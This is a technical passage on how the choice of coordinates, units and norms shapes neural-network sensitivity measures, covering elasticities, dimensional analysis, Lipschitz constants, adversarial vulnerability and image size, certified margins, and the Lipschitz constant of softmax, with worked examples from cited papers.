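For inputs without a natural zero, the usual alternative is to multiply each derivative by the input's standard deviation $s_i$ over a dataset, giving $s_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. This is the gradient with respect to the standardized input. Shifting the input changes neither factor, and changing its units multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number. The product is the predicted change in output when the input rises by one standard deviation. Dividing it by the output's standard deviation $s_f$ removes the remaining unit, that of the output.

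However, the result depends on the dataset. If the planks in a timber yard have standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 4 kilograms, the scaled derivatives are 1.5 euros for length and 0.8 for mass. If another yard cuts its planks to nearly equal length, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the scaled derivatives for the same network, plank and units are 0.3 euros for length and 0.8 for mass, so mass now has the larger one.

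| Change | Derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ | Elasticity | Derivative times $s_i/s_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input multiplied by a positive constant | changes | same | same |
| Constant added to the input | same | changes | same |
| Output multiplied by a positive constant | changes | same | same |
| Constant added to the output | same | changes | same |
| Positive input replaced by its square | changes | halves | changes |
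| Another input replaced by its sum with this one | changes | changes | changes |
| Different dataset, same network and point | same | same | changes |

The last column does not account for correlations between inputs. The section on generalization covers measures that use the full covariance matrix.

Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe a software package that computes the derivatives at every example in a dataset and reports three summaries for each input: their mean, their standard deviation and their root mean square. In one demonstration, a network learns

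$$Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2 + \text{noise}$$

from three inputs, the third of which is irrelevant. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is $2X_1$, which averages out to about zero, so the mean alone would suggest that $X_1$ has no effect. Its standard deviation of about 2 reveals the nonlinear dependence. For $X_2$ the derivative is nearly constant, and for $X_3$ the root mean square is 0.03.

They advise normalizing the inputs first, because the derivatives otherwise depend on each variable's scale. In this demonstration the inputs already have a standard deviation of one. If $X_1$ were measured in a unit a hundred times smaller, the root mean square of its derivative would be 0.02 instead of 2, below that of the irrelevant input.

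Their other main example predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand from the temperature in degrees Celsius and the type of day. The derivative with respect to temperature is negative in winter, when people use heating, and positive in summer, when they use air conditioning. An elasticity would be a poor choice because it would be zero at 0 °C, however strongly demand responded to temperature.

Summarizing the derivatives over a dataset involves another choice. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, consider the whole family of power means

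$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})\right|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

which includes the average ($\alpha = 1$), the root mean square ($\alpha = 2$) and, in the limit, the maximum. They prove that each mean corresponds, up to a constant factor, to the largest change in outputs that small perturbations of one input can cause across the dataset, given one norm for the perturbations and another for the output changes. Choosing a summary thus means choosing a pair of norms. All these means are proportional to the scale of the variables, so the advice to normalize still applies.

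They propose plotting $M_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$, because a variable can be unimportant on average but very important in a small region. In their test function, $Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + 0.1\sqrt[3]{X_3}$, the third input looks nearly irrelevant at low $\alpha$ but overtakes the others at high $\alpha$, because the cube root is extremely steep near zero. This rise depends on the coordinate. With $u = \sqrt[3]{X_3}$ as the input, the derivative is 0.1 everywhere, so the curve is flat. Normalizing doesn't remove this dependence, because the re-encoding is nonlinear. The rise matters if disturbances have a typical size in $X_3$, but not if they have a typical size in $u$.

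Pizarroso and colleagues standardized all features in California census data and found that latitude and longitude had the largest root-mean-square effect on predicted house prices. Elasticities would not have been useful for these two inputs, because a percentage change in a coordinate depends on where its zero is set, which for latitude is the equator.

### Five inputs to a spunbond process

Spunbond fabrics consist of plastic filaments that an air stream tangles and drops onto a conveyor belt. Gramsch, Sarishvili and Schmeißer (2020), in *Analysis of the fiber laydown quality in spunbond processes with simulation experiments*, trained a small network on data from 205 simulations to predict how a filament lands. The inputs are the air speed, the suction pressure under the belt, and the filament's elastic modulus (stiffness), density and line density (mass per unit of length).

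They first compared the partial derivatives. On this evidence the two process settings mattered little, and line density had about ten times the effect of the other two filament properties. Because derivatives with respect to different inputs are hard to compare, they then computed the *average elasticity*, the mean of $|E_i|$ over the dataset:

| Input | Spread along the belt | Spread across the belt | Randomness of the laydown |
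|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.087 |
| Suction pressure | 0.0 | 0.00001 | 0.019 |
| Elastic modulus | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Density | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Line density | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.203 |

Air speed has the largest elasticity for the spread across the belt, more than twice that of line density, and the second largest for the other two outputs. Yet the abstract describes its effect on the spread as negligible compared with that of the filament's properties. Units could explain the disagreement. Gramsch and colleagues quote their derivatives without units, but typical air speeds are about 100 metres per second and typical line densities about 3.7 dtex (grams per ten kilometres). If the derivatives refer to these units, converting them to elasticities raises the sensitivity to air speed relative to line density by a factor of about 27.

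Taking absolute values also hides the sign of the elasticity. Increasing the filaments' stiffness makes them spread more widely along the belt when the stiffness is low, and less widely when it is high. Gramsch and colleagues noticed this in their plots and concluded that the average elasticity does not apply to that case.

Scaling by the standard deviation would make the result depend on the design of the experiment. The air speed stayed at its central value in 100 of the 205 simulations, which roughly halves its variance compared with the other 105 and lowers its standard deviation by almost 30%.

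The elasticities in the table also depend on the choice of inputs. An engineer could describe the same filaments by their diameter instead of their line density, which is proportional to the density times the square of the diameter. Making a filament of fixed diameter 1% denser also raises its line density by 1%, so the new elasticity for density is the sum of the old elasticities for density and line density. Increasing either of these properties reduces the spread along the belt. If this holds throughout the dataset, the average elasticity for density rises from 0.007 to 0.143, and the average for diameter is 0.272. Density was originally the least important filament property and now ranks well above stiffness, although the predictions are the same.

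### Sums of elasticities

The plank's elasticities, 0.75 and 0.25, add up to 1. The same is true of any network with ReLU units and no biases, provided that its output is a plain weighted sum. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies every layer by $c$, and $f(cx) = c f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

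$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sum_i E_i = 1,$$

wherever the derivatives exist and $f \neq 0$. This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, in the case of degree one. If $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$, the sum is $k$.

An individual elasticity can be negative or greater than 1. For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, the output is 5 and the elasticities are 1.2 and −0.2. With a bias of 5 inside the ReLU, the output is 10, the input elasticities are 0.6 and −0.1, and the bias has an elasticity of 0.5. In deeper ReLU networks, the elasticities of the inputs and all the biases sum to 1, because scaling both by $c$ scales every layer by $c$. Shifting the input coordinates changes the first-layer biases, and therefore changes how much of this total comes from the inputs.

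The rule also limits what a bias-free network can learn. Kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, has an elasticity of 1 with respect to mass and 2 with respect to speed, which add up to 3. A bias-free ReLU network that receives mass and speed cannot match both elasticities at any point, because its own always add up to 1.

### Dimensional analysis

A change of coordinates comes with an adjusted network, so it puts no restriction on the function. A law of physics has to meet a stricter requirement, because the same formula must hold in all consistent units without adjustment. This restricts the elasticities. Let a unit such as the metre appear with exponent $a_i$ in input $x_i$ and $a_0$ in the output. Changing that unit multiplies the inputs by $c^{a_i}$ and the output by $c^{a_0}$, and the argument that gave Euler's theorem now gives

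$$\sum_i a_i E_i = a_0,$$

one condition for each independent unit.

We can check published elasticities this way. Hautphenne and colleagues list elasticities for a small example with 11 parameters, all rates per unit of time. One output is the basic reproduction number $R_0$, which must exceed 1 for the population to grow. It has no unit, so its elasticities must sum to zero, and the published values do, to four decimal places. The population size at time 2 depends on the time as well as the rates. Its elasticities for the rates sum to 7.01, so its elasticity for time, which isn't listed, must also be 7.01.

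Sometimes the conditions determine the elasticities completely. Suppose the period of a pendulum depends on its length, the strength of gravity, its mass and the angle of release. Seconds appear only in the period (exponent 1) and in gravity (exponent −2), so gravity has an elasticity of −½. Metres appear in length and gravity, so length has ½. Kilograms appear only in the mass, which must therefore have an elasticity of zero. The period is

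$$\sqrt{\text{length}/\text{gravity}}\cdot F(\text{angle}),$$

and only the function $F$ is left to learn from data. The general result is the Buckingham Pi theorem. A relationship between $m$ quantities involving $k$ independent units can be written as a relationship between $m - k$ dimensionless products of their powers. The pendulum has five quantities, three units and two such groups.

*Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) applies this to learning by combining the inputs into dimensionless groups, then training and predicting on those groups. In the pendulum example, a network would receive the angle, and multiplying its output by $\sqrt{\text{length}/\text{gravity}}$ would restore the units. The resulting model is *units-equivariant*, meaning its predictions convert correctly under any consistent change of units, exactly and without retraining. The method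 can be combined with models that respect other symmetries, such as rotations. The 2023 paper on covariance discussed in the first section, which shares three authors with this one, argues for independence from other coordinate choices.

Dimensional analysis also restricts the gradient in logarithmic coordinates. The logarithm of a dimensionless group is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a law with many inputs may vary along only a few directions in logarithmic space. *Many physical laws are ridge functions* (2016) connects this fact to *ridge functions*, which depend on their inputs only through a few weighted sums of them. *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models* (2016) applies the connection to active subspaces, the directions in which a function varies most according to its gradients across a dataset. With $n$ dimensionless groups among the inputs, the gradients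 with respect to the logarithms span at most $n + 1$ dimensions. They can span fewer, since a group may have no effect.

Dimensionless inputs still leave a choice of coordinates, because products and powers of dimensionless groups are also dimensionless. Suppose a network has elasticities of 0.5 and 0.4 with respect to two groups $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. If we use $\pi_1$ and $\pi_1\pi_2$ instead, the elasticities become 0.1 and 0.4, so the second input now ranks higher. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) presents algorithms for finding unique and relevant groups, which would at least make the choice systematic.

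The inputs must also include every constant that has units. The California housing data omits construction costs, interest rates and other quantities that affect the price. If we treat counts and angles as pure numbers, its only inputs with units are income, in dollars per year, and house age, in years. The output is a price in dollars, so the conditions for dollars and years force both elasticities to be 1. A units-equivariant network would therefore have to predict that a house twice as old costs twice as much. An ordinary network can absorb the missing constants into its weights.

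### An elasticity inside an epidemic model

Alsammani and Martcheva (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics*, study models in which a neural network supplies one unknown part of a set of known equations. In their main example the network computes the transmission rate $\beta$ from the numbers of susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people. Their *neural elasticity* is the elasticity of this rate with respect to the number of susceptible people $S$, evaluated at the disease-free state:

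$$\varepsilon_S = \frac{S}{\beta}\,\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial S}.$$

In this model, $R_0$ is proportional to $\beta S$. If 1% more people enter the population, $S$ at the disease-free state rises by 1%, and $R_0$ changes by $1 + \varepsilon_S$ per cent. With a constant transmission rate, $\varepsilon_S = 0$ and $R_0$ also rises by 1%. If $\varepsilon_S$ is below −1, an influx of susceptible people lowers $R_0$, which cannot happen in the classical model. A nonzero $\varepsilon_S$ also breaks the unit condition for people, because the network's weights then contain a population size missing from the list of parameters.

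Alsammani and Martcheva report no value of $\varepsilon_S$ from a trained network. Their numerical example uses three constructed transmission rates that depend only on the number of infectious people $I$, so $\varepsilon_S$ is zero for all of them. The elasticity with respect to $I$ wouldn't help either, because it is zero at $I = 0$ whatever the slope. They instead use $\beta'(0)/\beta(0)$, the relative change in transmission rate per infectious person. This ratio has a unit, but they compare it with a threshold in the same unit, so the comparison doesn't depend on the unit used to count people. When the ratio is above the threshold, 0.1155 in the example, the infection can persist even when transmission falls slightly below the level at which $R_0 = 1$.

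The ratios for the three rates are −0.050, 0.271 and 0.217, which fall on both sides of the threshold, and the values of $R_0$ are 1.99, 0.80 and 1.99. All three rates still produce exactly the same epidemic from the chosen starting point, because they differ only when $I$ is below 1.35 and $I$ never drops below 3 in the simulation. Similarly, a trained network's derivatives at the disease-free state can be computed exactly, but they depend on how the network extrapolates unless the data include states near the disease-free state.

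## Norm choice in Lipschitz constants and adversarial vulnerability

Elasticities and scaled derivatives describe how an output responds to one input at a time. An adversarial attack changes all the pixels of an image together, each by too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier pick the wrong label. To measure how sensitive a network is to such attacks, we need a *norm*, which gives the size of a change in many inputs as a single number. The usual measure of worst-case sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, whose value depends on the norms chosen for the inputs and outputs and on the units of each.

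### Dual norms and operator norms

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the constant with both norms written out:

$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal X)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the input norm, $\beta$ is the output norm, and $x$ and $y$ range over a region $\mathcal X$. The constant is global if $\mathcal X$ is the whole input space and local otherwise.

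Three norms are common. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value. All three belong to the family $\|x\|_p = (\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$.

For a smooth function with one output, the Lipschitz constant over a convex region is the largest *dual norm* of the gradient in that region. The dual norm is the largest first-order change that a displacement of size one can cause:

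$$\|\nabla f\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\nabla f^\top\delta.$$

Suppose an attacker may change every entry by up to 1, which is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The best attack moves each entry according to the sign of its derivative, which raises the output by the sum of the absolute derivatives, so the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the entry with the largest absolute derivative, so the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and in general the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

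With several outputs, the *operator norm* of the Jacobian replaces the dual norm. It is the largest $\|J\delta\|_\beta$ over displacements with $\|\delta\|_\alpha \le 1$. If both norms are $\ell_2$, it is the largest singular value. If both are $\ell_\infty$, it is the largest sum of absolute values in a row, and if both are $\ell_1$, the largest such sum in a column. The two-output plank network from the first section has the rows $(3,\ 0.2)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, so its three operator norms are 3.01, 3.2 and 3. These are also its Lipschitz constants, because the network is linear. The three norms can't differ much with only two inputs, but the possible difference grows with the number of inputs.

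Rotating the axes preserves $\ell_2$ norms but can change $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. If one axis points along the price gradient $(3,\ 0.2)$, the gradient becomes $(3.01,\ 0)$ and its $\ell_1$ norm falls from 3.2 to 3.01. The $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant for colour images also depends on whether each pixel is stored as red, green and blue or as brightness and two colour differences.

### Units and margins

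A Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the inputs as well as on the norms. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same change in the image is numerically 255 times as large, so the Lipschitz constant is 255 times smaller. Many networks use yet another scale. For example, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz constant of 1 in those units is about 5 on the scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 255.

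The Lipschitz constant also depends on the output scale, which can be chosen freely. Dividing the logits of any $L$-Lipschitz classifier by $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing the label it assigns to any image, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, citing earlier work. A small constant alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

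The Lipschitz constant becomes informative when we compare it with the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) use this comparison in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* to certify individual predictions. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant when both inputs and outputs are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An input perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ norm $\epsilon$ changes each score by at most $K\epsilon$, and so changes the difference between two scores by at most $2K\epsilon$. If the margin $M$ exceeds $2K\epsilon$, the predicted label cannot change.

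Anil and colleagues print the condition as $M > K\epsilon/2$, which is too weak. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and the two scores $x$ and $-x$, so $K = 1$. At $x = 1$ the margin is 2, and the printed condition would certify the label for $\epsilon = 1.5$. But moving $x$ by 1.5, to $-0.5$, reverses the label. The correct factor on $K\epsilon$ depends on the output norm. With $\ell_2$ for the outputs it is $\sqrt2$ instead of 2, because the difference of two scores has a gradient with entries 1 and −1, whose $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt2$.

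The certified radius, $M/(2K)$, covers the same set of images after either change of scale. Dividing the logits by $L$ divides both $M$ and $K$ by $L$, so the radius stays the same. Switching to pixels from 0 to 255 multiplies the radius by 255, which matches the change in pixel values. The norm still matters, since an $\ell_2$ radius and an $\ell_\infty$ radius cover differently shaped sets. Anil and colleagues therefore constrain the weights' singular values to 1 for $\ell_2$ and limit their absolute row sums for $\ell_\infty$.

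### Equal derivatives for every pixel

Consider a gradient with $d$ entries, all equal to $1/\sqrt d$. Its $\ell_2$ norm is 1, so a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 raises the output by at most 1. Its $\ell_1$ norm is $d/\sqrt d = \sqrt d$, so adding 1 to every entry of the input raises the output by $\sqrt d$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so the network's sensitivity at the same point is 1 if perturbations are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm and about 388 if they are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

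These numbers are for perturbations of different sizes. Changing every entry by 1 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 388. If we change each pixel by one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the $\ell_\infty$ calculation gives an output change of $388/255 \approx 1.52$. This perturbation also has Euclidean length 1.52, and the $\ell_2$ calculation gives the same output change.

The two norms differ here because the gradient is spread evenly. If all of the gradient were in one entry, both norms would be 1, and changing the other 150,527 pixel values would have no first-order effect on the output. In general, the $\ell_1$ norm is between 1 and $\sqrt d$ times the $\ell_2$ norm, and the ratio is larger when the gradient is spread more evenly over the chosen coordinates.

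### Image size at initialization

Larger images contain more information, so one might expect them to be easier to classify robustly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that ordinary networks become more vulnerable as images grow. Their argument starts from a first-order approximation. For a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase in the training loss is about

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*,$$

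with the gradient taken with respect to the input. They average this dual norm over images, whereas a Lipschitz constant takes the maximum.

Adversarial perturbations change the output more than random noise of the same size because the effects of changing each pixel add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose the output's derivative with respect to each of $d$ pixels has size $1/\sqrt d$. Changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ with a random sign typically changes the output by about $\epsilon$, while an attacker who matches each sign to that of the derivative changes it by $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

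Derivatives of this size arise from the way people initialize networks. To keep the output of a neuron connected to all $d$ pixels from growing with the number of inputs, the standard procedure draws its weights with variance $1/d$. A typical weight is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, and the sum of their absolute values is of order $\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and co-authors had earlier predicted growth proportional to $d$, but they did not allow for the smaller weights.

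The proof for deep networks counts paths. In a ReLU network, the derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and nothing otherwise. Standard initialization gives the weights into a neuron with $n$ inputs a mean of zero and a variance of $2/n$, and the proof assumes that each ReLU is active half the time. Contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. Each step along a path contributes a factor of $(2/n)\cdot\tfrac12 = 1/n$. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_k$, this gives

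$$\underbrace{n_1\cdots n_k}_{\text{number of paths}}\cdot\frac{1}{d\,n_1\cdots n_k} = \frac1d.$$

The hidden widths cancel, so a typical derivative is again about $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient's $\ell_2$ norm stays near 1 for every image size, while its $\ell_1$ norm grows as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same scaling for convolutional networks, including those with strided convolutions, which skip positions. The theorems don't cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

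### The network and the perturbation budget

It might seem that larger images are a problem only under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, since the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient doesn't grow. But holding $\epsilon$ fixed has a different meaning in each norm. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$, the $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation is $\epsilon\,d^{1/p}$. The gradient's dual norm is of order $d^{1/q-1/2}$, and since $1/p + 1/q = 1$,

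$$\epsilon\,d^{1/p}\cdot d^{1/q-1/2} = \epsilon\sqrt d$$

for every $p$. The table gives the orders of magnitude.

| Norm of the perturbation | Size when every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ | Dual norm of the gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ | $\sqrt d$ | $\epsilon\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon\sqrt d$ | 1 | $\epsilon\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon d$ | $1/\sqrt d$ | $\epsilon\sqrt d$ |

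All the growth comes from the gradient in the $\ell_\infty$ row and from the perturbation in the $\ell_2$ row. The norm determines how the growth divides between the two, so we can't use this division to say how much of the growth is due to the network.

Whether adversarial vulnerability grows with image size depends on the limit placed on the perturbation. If the limit is the same Euclidean length for all image sizes, a randomly initialized network is no more vulnerable on large images than on small ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prefer a fixed change per pixel because it keeps the ratio of the perturbation's Euclidean length to the image's the same across image sizes. They hope this corresponds to a constant threshold of human perception, but leave the search for a norm that matches perception to others.

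Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with an $s\times s$ block of copies, which multiplies the input dimension $d$ by $s^2$. A classifier for the enlarged image can average each block and pass the result to a network for the original size. The derivative with respect to each copy is then $1/s^2$ of the derivative with respect to the original pixel, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is unchanged. With a fixed change per pixel, this classifier is therefore no more vulnerable than the original network.

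In a randomly initialized network for the enlarged image, the derivatives with respect to the copies of one pixel have random signs. Their sum has the same typical size as the derivative in a network for the original image, but the sum of their absolute values is about $s$ times larger. The additional vulnerability therefore comes from perturbations that change copies of the same pixel by different amounts, and no enlarged image contains such differences. The random network is $s$ times as vulnerable as the averaging classifier under a fixed change per pixel. The factor is also $s$ under a fixed Euclidean length, because the averaging classifier becomes less vulnerable as the image grows. The factor therefore comes from the difference between the networks and does not depend on which of these budgets we choose.

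### Image size after training

The proof covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. For each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and very similar structure. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

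The average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images grew linearly with $\sqrt d$, as it does at initialization, and vulnerability rose with it. $\sqrt d$ increased eightfold, from 55 for the smallest images to 443 for the largest. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at all four sizes.

They also trained networks on attacked images, generating the attacks by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and keeps the total change within the limit. As they strengthened the attacks used in training, the gradient norm grew less steeply with image size, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. With this training, all four image sizes had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, as if the network first shrank each image back to its original size, which is what the averaging classifier above does.

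Enlarged copies are artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrinking the images from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. But PGD training gave better trade-offs on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so the additional pixels contained useful information.

Other researchers, including Gilmer and Shafahi, had attributed the effect of dimension to how the data are distributed. They proved that robust classification becomes harder when the data spread evenly over many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images don't spread this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. Their enlargement experiment supports this objection, since copying pixels adds dimensions without adding variation to the data.

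The first-order approximation was also fairly accurate. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, regardless of the training method. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across these networks, so training against attacks in one norm also protected against attacks in the other. The proportionality factor changes with image size.

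Two of their results show the limits of reasoning from initialization. They prove that average pooling, which replaces a block of activations by its mean, reduces the gradient at initialization. Trained networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strides, but their gradients were about ten times larger than the theory predicts. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew as $\sqrt d$. They suggest that away from the training data, gradients tend to return to their values at initialization.

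Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that training increases the Lipschitz constant. In fully connected networks trained on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, a lower bound on the constant rose 63-fold during training for a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold for one with 65,536. The theory of random networks can therefore predict how sensitivity scales with image size, but not how large it will be after training.

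### Exact constants and bounds

Finding the exact constant requires searching the whole region for the worst point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ constant of every ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description.

LipMIP computes the Lipschitz constant of small ReLU networks exactly. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the gradient is a product of weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero. LipMIP represents each ReLU by a variable that is 0 or 1, adds constraints that tie these variables to the input, and uses a standard solver to maximize the gradient's dual norm. Its worst-case running time is exponential.

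Jordan and Dimakis also had to deal with the kink of the ReLU, where automatic differentiation can return a wrong derivative. For example, the function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, but PyTorch sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes a derivative of 2 at $x = 0$ instead of 1. They prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights that has probability zero under any continuous distribution.

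Exact values made it possible to measure the errors of other methods. The table compares some of these methods on small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and on other networks trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Type of result | Error, ones and sevens | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at random points | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 0% |
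| LipLP, which lets the 0-or-1 variables take values in between | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of the layers' operator norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

For the last row, Jordan and Dimakis multiply the product, which bounds the $\ell_2$ constant, by $\sqrt d$ to get a bound for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The digits have 784 pixels, so the factor is 28. This factor is exact only when the gradient is spread evenly over all the pixels, which is unlikely for images with a black border.

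The exact method also showed that, on a synthetic dataset, penalizing large weights surprisingly led to a higher Lipschitz constant than no regularization, while training on adversarial examples gave the lowest.

Exact methods can't handle large networks, so Khromov and Singh compute lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, using $\ell_2$ norms throughout. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of the data. The upper bound is the product of the layers' largest singular values. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude.

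They argue that, in the region where data occur, the lower bound is much closer to the true constant than the upper bound is. In a two-dimensional example, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389, and a search over a million points found a maximum of 144. For ResNet18, a smaller network, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms at these blends were less than twice as large. The table above is consistent with this, since an error of −42% means that the true constant is 1.7 times the estimate. But none of these checks rules out a much steeper slope far from the data, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

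Another weakness of the product bound is that it depends on the coordinates of the hidden layers. For example, a network of two ReLU units with an identity matrix on either side has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the bound is also 1 because both matrices have a largest singular value of 1. If we multiply the first unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the network computes the same function, but the largest singular values become 10 and 1, and the bound rises to 10. We can make the bound as large as we like by rescaling hidden activations, whereas the only coordinates and norms that affect the true constant are those of the input and output.

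### Softmax

Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and transformers also use it to distribute attention among tokens. Many papers assume that its $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is 1, and one claims ¼. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant is exactly ½ in every $\ell_p$ norm, provided that inputs and outputs are measured in the same norm.

The proof is short. If $s$ is the list of output probabilities, the Jacobian has the entries $s_i(1 - s_i)$ on the diagonal and $-s_is_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to

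$$s_i(1-s_i) + s_i\sum_{j\ne i}s_j = 2s_i(1-s_i) \le \tfrac12,$$

so the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm is at most ½. The matrix is symmetric, so the $\ell_1$ norm has the same limit. For all other $p$, a classical inequality bounds the operator norm by a weighted geometric mean of these two, which is again at most ½.

The constant $1/2$ cannot be made smaller. With two outputs at probability ½ each, raising one logit by a small amount $t$ and lowering the other by $t$ changes the probabilities by $t/2$ and $-t/2$. The output change is half the input change, so the ratio is $1/2$ in every norm. With more than two outputs and $1 < p < \infty$, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to $1/2$ but never reaches it, because softmax never makes a probability exactly zero. Nair measured ratios of up to 0.4999 in attention scores from the language model GPT-2 and up to 0.4995 in those from Qwen3-8B.

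This independence from the norm is rare, and it relies on using the same norm for logits and probabilities. If we measure logits in $\ell_\infty$ and probabilities in $\ell_1$, the same example gives a ratio of 1, which is the largest possible. With $\ell_1$ for logits and $\ell_\infty$ for probabilities, the constant is the largest possible entry of the Jacobian, ¼. Units matter too, because multiplying the logits by an inverse temperature $\lambda$ before applying softmax changes the same-norm constant to $\lambda/2$. If we divide a classifier's logits by $L$ to make it 1-Lipschitz, we need $\lambda = L$ to recover the original probabilities, so the bound for the whole system is still $L/2$.

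### Root-mean-square norms for transformers

Ordinary self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, even though softmax does, because the scores that enter the softmax are products of two activation vectors, so their slope grows with the activations. Newhouse and colleagues trained modified transformers that do have a Lipschitz bound, which they measured with a norm designed for comparing layers of different widths.

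The *root-mean-square* (RMS) norm of a vector with $d$ entries is its Euclidean length divided by $\sqrt d$. If all entries have a size of about 1, the RMS norm is about 1 for any width, while the Euclidean length grows as $\sqrt d$. Copying every entry several times doesn't change the RMS norm, but padding the vector with zeros lowers it. For a matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the corresponding operator norm is

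$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS}\to\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}}\;\|W\|_2,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value.

An image perturbation of RMS size $\epsilon$ has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, the same length as a perturbation that changes every pixel by $\epsilon$. A Lipschitz constant measured in the RMS norm therefore already accounts for the per-pixel budget, and it grows as $\sqrt d$ for a randomly initialized network with one output.

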